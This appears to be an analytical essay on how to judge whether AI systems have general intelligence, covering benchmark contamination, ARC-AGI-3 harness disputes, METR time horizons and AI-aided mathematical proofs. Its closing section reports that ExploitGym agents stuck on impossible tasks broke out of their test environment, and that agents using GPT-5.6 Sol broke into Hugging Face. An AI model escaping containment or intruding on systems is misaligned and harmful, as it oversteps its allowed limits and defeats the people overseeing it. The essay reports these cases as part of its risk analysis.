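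OpenAI's charter has an economic standard: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether AI meets this standard matters a great deal to workers, but it is slow to check, and much valuable work is physical. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship, sets physical work aside and asks only whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He concedes that this leaves out most jobs.

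Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed the hardest test, which the Free Press Journal described in October 2026. The test is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be powerful evidence of scientific originality if the training data included nothing written after 1911, though a system that passed might still be very bad at other tasks, such as managing a project. Failure would show little, because almost every human would fail too, and the text that survives from before 1911 may not be enough to train a capable model.

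### Why a high score can mislead

Passing a test is weaker evidence of general intelligence if narrow systems may have trained on its questions. Suppose a generally intelligent system has a 90% chance of passing and a narrow one has a 5% chance. A pass then favours general intelligence by 18 to 1. If half of all narrow systems have trained on the questions or close copies, and those systems also pass 90% of the time, narrow systems overall would pass 47.5% of the time. A pass would then favour general intelligence by only about 1.9 to 1. This can happen unintentionally, because developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which often includes published tests.

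Keeping test questions secret makes a high score stronger evidence of general intelligence. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on a contest based on Chollet's puzzles, counts a score as a record only if the system achieved it on unpublished puzzles. But developers can still train a model on thousands of similar puzzles of their own, and that model may then solve the secret ones without being much better at learning anything else.

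A test can also have weak construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability it is named after. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives an example. More than 1,300 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. The question counted a machine as equal to people if it did well enough on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they took the forecast at face value, they would want the safe transition to AGI to be a global priority. They agreed with the 96% but thought it meant very little, because exam scores don't even tell us whether AI will replace workers.

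Their criticism has held up well. In mathematics, AI has since gone far beyond graduate exams, yet the best models still fall short of what employers expect from staff. The exams were still somewhat informative, since the models that improved at them also got better at research. But a 96% forecast about exams should not be read as a 96% forecast about everything that "parity" suggests. Forecasters had a good reason to choose exams, because anyone can check the results. A question about whether AI can do "most human work" would be closer to what people care about but much harder to resolve.

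Exams are better evidence of general ability in people than in AI models because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who passes a law exam can almost certainly also follow a conversation and learn a new filing system. An AI model's success at one task is a much less reliable guide to its other abilities. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the company's tasks that involved checking on training runs but only 25% of its complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. A benchmark with nine checking tasks for every coding task would give them about 74%. With the proportions reversed, they would score about 30%. Both scores would be correct, but neither would measure "research ability" in general.

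Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. This dependence has become the main point of dispute about one of the best-known tests of general intelligence.

### From under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Each game shows the player a grid of coloured cells and a set of possible actions, but not the rules or the goal. Players have to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, and then win. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed on their first try. A system scores 100% if it finishes every level in no more actions than the human baseline.

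The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize didn't select for skill at puzzles. It is the median number of actions among those who finished a level. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading AI system scored under 1% at first.

| Date in 2026 | System | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
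|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, and also covered users' complaints about the model's faults.

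In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for announcing the "AGI era" on the strength of the adapted setup's higher score. ARC Prize thinks a true AGI should be able to succeed with the standard setup, which is also the same for every company's models.

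But the adapted setup is arguably a fairer comparison with people, who remember their reasoning from one move to the next. It also gives the model no information about the games. ARC Prize's own results suggest that the low scores were mostly due to lost memory. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it did. When it kept its memory, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning.

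Other setups deserve more suspicion. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% without this help and 95% with it, though the 95% came from rerunning low-scoring games at a higher setting and keeping the better score. The designers had already worked out how to approach such games, so some of the intelligence was theirs. A person who needed a specialist to invent a method for each new kind of problem would not be a very general thinker.

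The adapted runs are still good evidence that some models can now explore an unfamiliar system and learn its rules about as quickly as an ordinary person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more actions than people even when it solved a game, but GPT-6 Astra used fewer than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It tracked the games in its own compact notation. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that earlier models had often understood what a single action did but not the game as a whole.

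A high score on these games isn't good evidence that AI systems can learn any skill a person can. The games have fixed rules and clear endings, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in a contest on ARC-AGI-2, an older version of the test that uses visual puzzles, rose from 24% to 91% in a year. The teams built the winning programs to solve these puzzles, so a high score on a test of general reasoning can't by itself show that a system is general.

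### Long tasks and real work

METR defines a model's time horizon as how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

These results are a better sign of generality than exam scores, because a long task requires a system to plan, notice mistakes and recover from them. But most of the tasks involve software, and a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do whatever a person does in 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports that performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. For example, a program may pass every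 automatic check and still be too badly organised to use.

The exact horizons are also uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that reasonable changes to the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human task times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's data are therefore more reliable for estimating AI's rate of improvement than its current level of ability.

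Tests on ordinary work give much shorter horizons. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take people two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of a few hours at most, roughly a tenth of METR's highest figure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two horizons for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The one extrapolated from other benchmarks is 26.7 hours, 133 times as long as the one based on OpenAI's internal data, which would be about 12 minutes.

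Naam is right that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work, but a factor of 133 probably overstates the difference. His figure of 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement. Employees may also give an AI tasks that are impossible, or that nobody could do without background knowledge, and a new human employee would fail some of those too.

Another critique, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, argues that METR's figures are too low because they require the same success rate from AI at every task length, even though people also fail more often as tasks get longer. If skilled people finish only 40% of some very long tasks, an AI that finishes 45% is doing better than they are. METR has given these human success rates less weight because it didn't give its testers much incentive to finish long tasks. To know whether AI has reached the human level, we need to know how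 often well-motivated people succeed.

The research group Epoch AI has tried to judge models by the standard it uses for its own staff, giving them some of its regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the criteria in October, which fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the newer models tested in November met that standard either. Epoch is one small organisation with unusual work, but its test is close to what OpenAI's charter means by AGI. *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores don't show whether it meets the charter's definition, and that OpenAI published no result for it on GDPval, a test based on professional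 work.

Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It researched, wrote and designed a website that he thinks would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless set of web pages with tests, and the second was a childish game. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but identified none of them on its own.

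AI models' judgement is improving too. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing AI evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Sceptics who cite models' poor judgement should say how much it would have to improve to change their minds.

### What the Riemann proof shows

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

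Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of algebraic computation open since the late 1970s. The first result was therefore not a fluke, and AI from more than one company can do original mathematics of great importance.

The models can't have trained on the answers to these problems, because nobody had solved them. In that respect, an open problem is a better test than any benchmark. The proofs also refute the old objection that language models can only repeat what people have already written. Hassabis's test is meant to detect the same kind of originality, although a theory in physics must also agree with observation.

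The proofs are weaker evidence of breadth. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check each step and the AI can discard any number of failed attempts without taking up anyone's time. Few other kinds of work allow this. Alpöge also contributed a good deal. In a statement Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

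Our evidence that great mathematicians have general intelligence comes from the rest of their lives, not from their theorems. Likewise, the evidence that Claude has general intelligence has to come from the range of things it does, from writing software to teaching poetry. The proof extends that range in the area where Claude is strongest.

### The debate in *Nature*

Months before these proofs, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026) that AI was already generally intelligent. They start by assuming that people have general intelligence. Since no person is good at everything and people vary enormously, they think it would be unfair to expect an AI to be perfect or to match every expert. They conclude that if individual humans have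 general intelligence, current language models do too.

Chen and colleagues suggest judging AI as we judge people, by accumulating evidence instead of using one decisive test. Erika Johnson, in an account for the University of California, describes their three levels of evidence. The first is roughly what passing Turing's test requires, including basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues thought that AI had reached the first two, and that it didn't need the third to count as generally intelligent because hardly any humans reach it. The November proofs give AI a strong claim to the third level too, at least in mathematics.

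The comparison with people is both the strongest and the weakest part of the argument. We can learn a lot about a stranger from a short conversation and a few exam results because we already know how human abilities correlate. We don't know this about AI, and the two sides disagree about whether its abilities correlate. OpenAI's uneven results show that success at one task can be a poor guide to success at a similar one. Chen and colleagues can reply that AI now succeeds at too wide a range of tasks for any list of narrow talents to explain. This is a good reply, and it has become stronger since February.

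They also reject the objection that language models lack general intelligence because the models act only when given a task. In their view, intelligence doesn't require autonomy. An adviser who spoke only when asked could still be brilliant. This seems right, but it means a system could be intelligent without the autonomy that most fears about AI involve.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a critical reply to Chen and colleagues, objects that they slip from general intelligence to AGI, and suggests that their question is the real problem. The slip matters because many people use "AGI" to mean a machine that could replace most workers or transform the world. Someone could accept that today's models have general intelligence in the sense that an ordinary person does, and still deny that they are AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it.

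Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* made a similar case in 2023, when models were much weaker. It compares them to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but general, because people could program it for many purposes. The comparison is useful because it separates generality from skill. But computer scientists can define what makes a computer general-purpose and prove that a given design qualifies. General intelligence has no comparable definition, so the claim about AI has to rest on a pattern of successes and failures.

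Chen and colleagues now have the stronger case on their own definition. It would be hard to name a standard that almost all adults meet, that a computer could in principle meet through text alone, and that the best models clearly fail, apart from learning permanently from experience. That exception is serious, since general intelligence includes the ability to learn. The sceptics are still right on the economic definition. Neither conclusion needs extraordinary evidence, because most of the disagreement is about which definition to use.

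### Moved goalposts and better tests

Critics of AI have repeatedly replaced one test with another after machines passed it. Chen and colleagues call hypotheses that are revised to discount each new success "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". But some of the changes were justified. Many people once thought that playing chess well required general intelligence. The computer that beat the world champion in 1997 proved them wrong, because it could do nothing else. Similarly, ELIZA's success at fooling human judges is a reason to require more evidence than a short conversation.

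A change of test is most convincing when its supporters announce the old test's limits in advance. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", so it isn't changing its standard by repeating this now. But it had also expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, and it admits that this was wrong.

Designing a better test doesn't cancel the result of the old one. Anyone who says that failing a test would show AI isn't general has to accept that passing it is at least some evidence that AI is general. If a sceptic had given AI a 10% chance of matching people's efficiency by the end of 2026, and a believer had given it 80%, a pass favours the believer's view of AI by 8 to 1. The sceptic may still have good reason to want a new test, but should begin it less confident in their scepticism.

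People who believe AGI is here or near also change the standard for it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of most economically valuable work, yet the company celebrated the arrival of the AGI era after a near-perfect score on a set of puzzle games. Lowering the standard after progress in one area is as bad as raising it. Both sides could avoid this by choosing a varied set of tasks beforehand, including some that nobody has trained AI to do, and agreeing on how well people do them.

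### What generality would mean for catastrophe

If AI has general intelligence, one common objection to forecasts of catastrophe, that machines will only ever be good at narrow tasks, is wrong. This may raise estimates of the total risk only modestly. If the first step in Carlsmith's chain, the arrival of highly capable systems, were certain and nothing else changed, his estimate would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%. The larger uncertainties are what such systems would try to do and whether people could stop them.

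Tests of general intelligence provide almost no evidence about either. ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own code inside a sealed environment and saw no sign of the model trying to break out. The agents in the ExploitGym test, which were stuck on impossible tasks, did break out. The situation and the way OpenAI had trained the agents explain that difference better than any measure of how general they were. People also differ enormously in how dangerous they are, even though they all have general intelligence.

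AI also doesn't have to be general to be dangerous. Some of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July used GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3 that month. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the score was low partly because the setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action. But anyone who had relied on the score to judge whether the model could do serious harm would have been badly misled.

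A system that excelled at hacking or designing viruses could cause a disaster even if it were bad at designing websites. Likewise, a system that excelled at AI research could speed up the development of its successors even if it failed at most other jobs. Governments that want early warning should therefore test for these abilities, and for whether people can still control the systems that have them, without waiting for researchers to agree that AGI has arrived.
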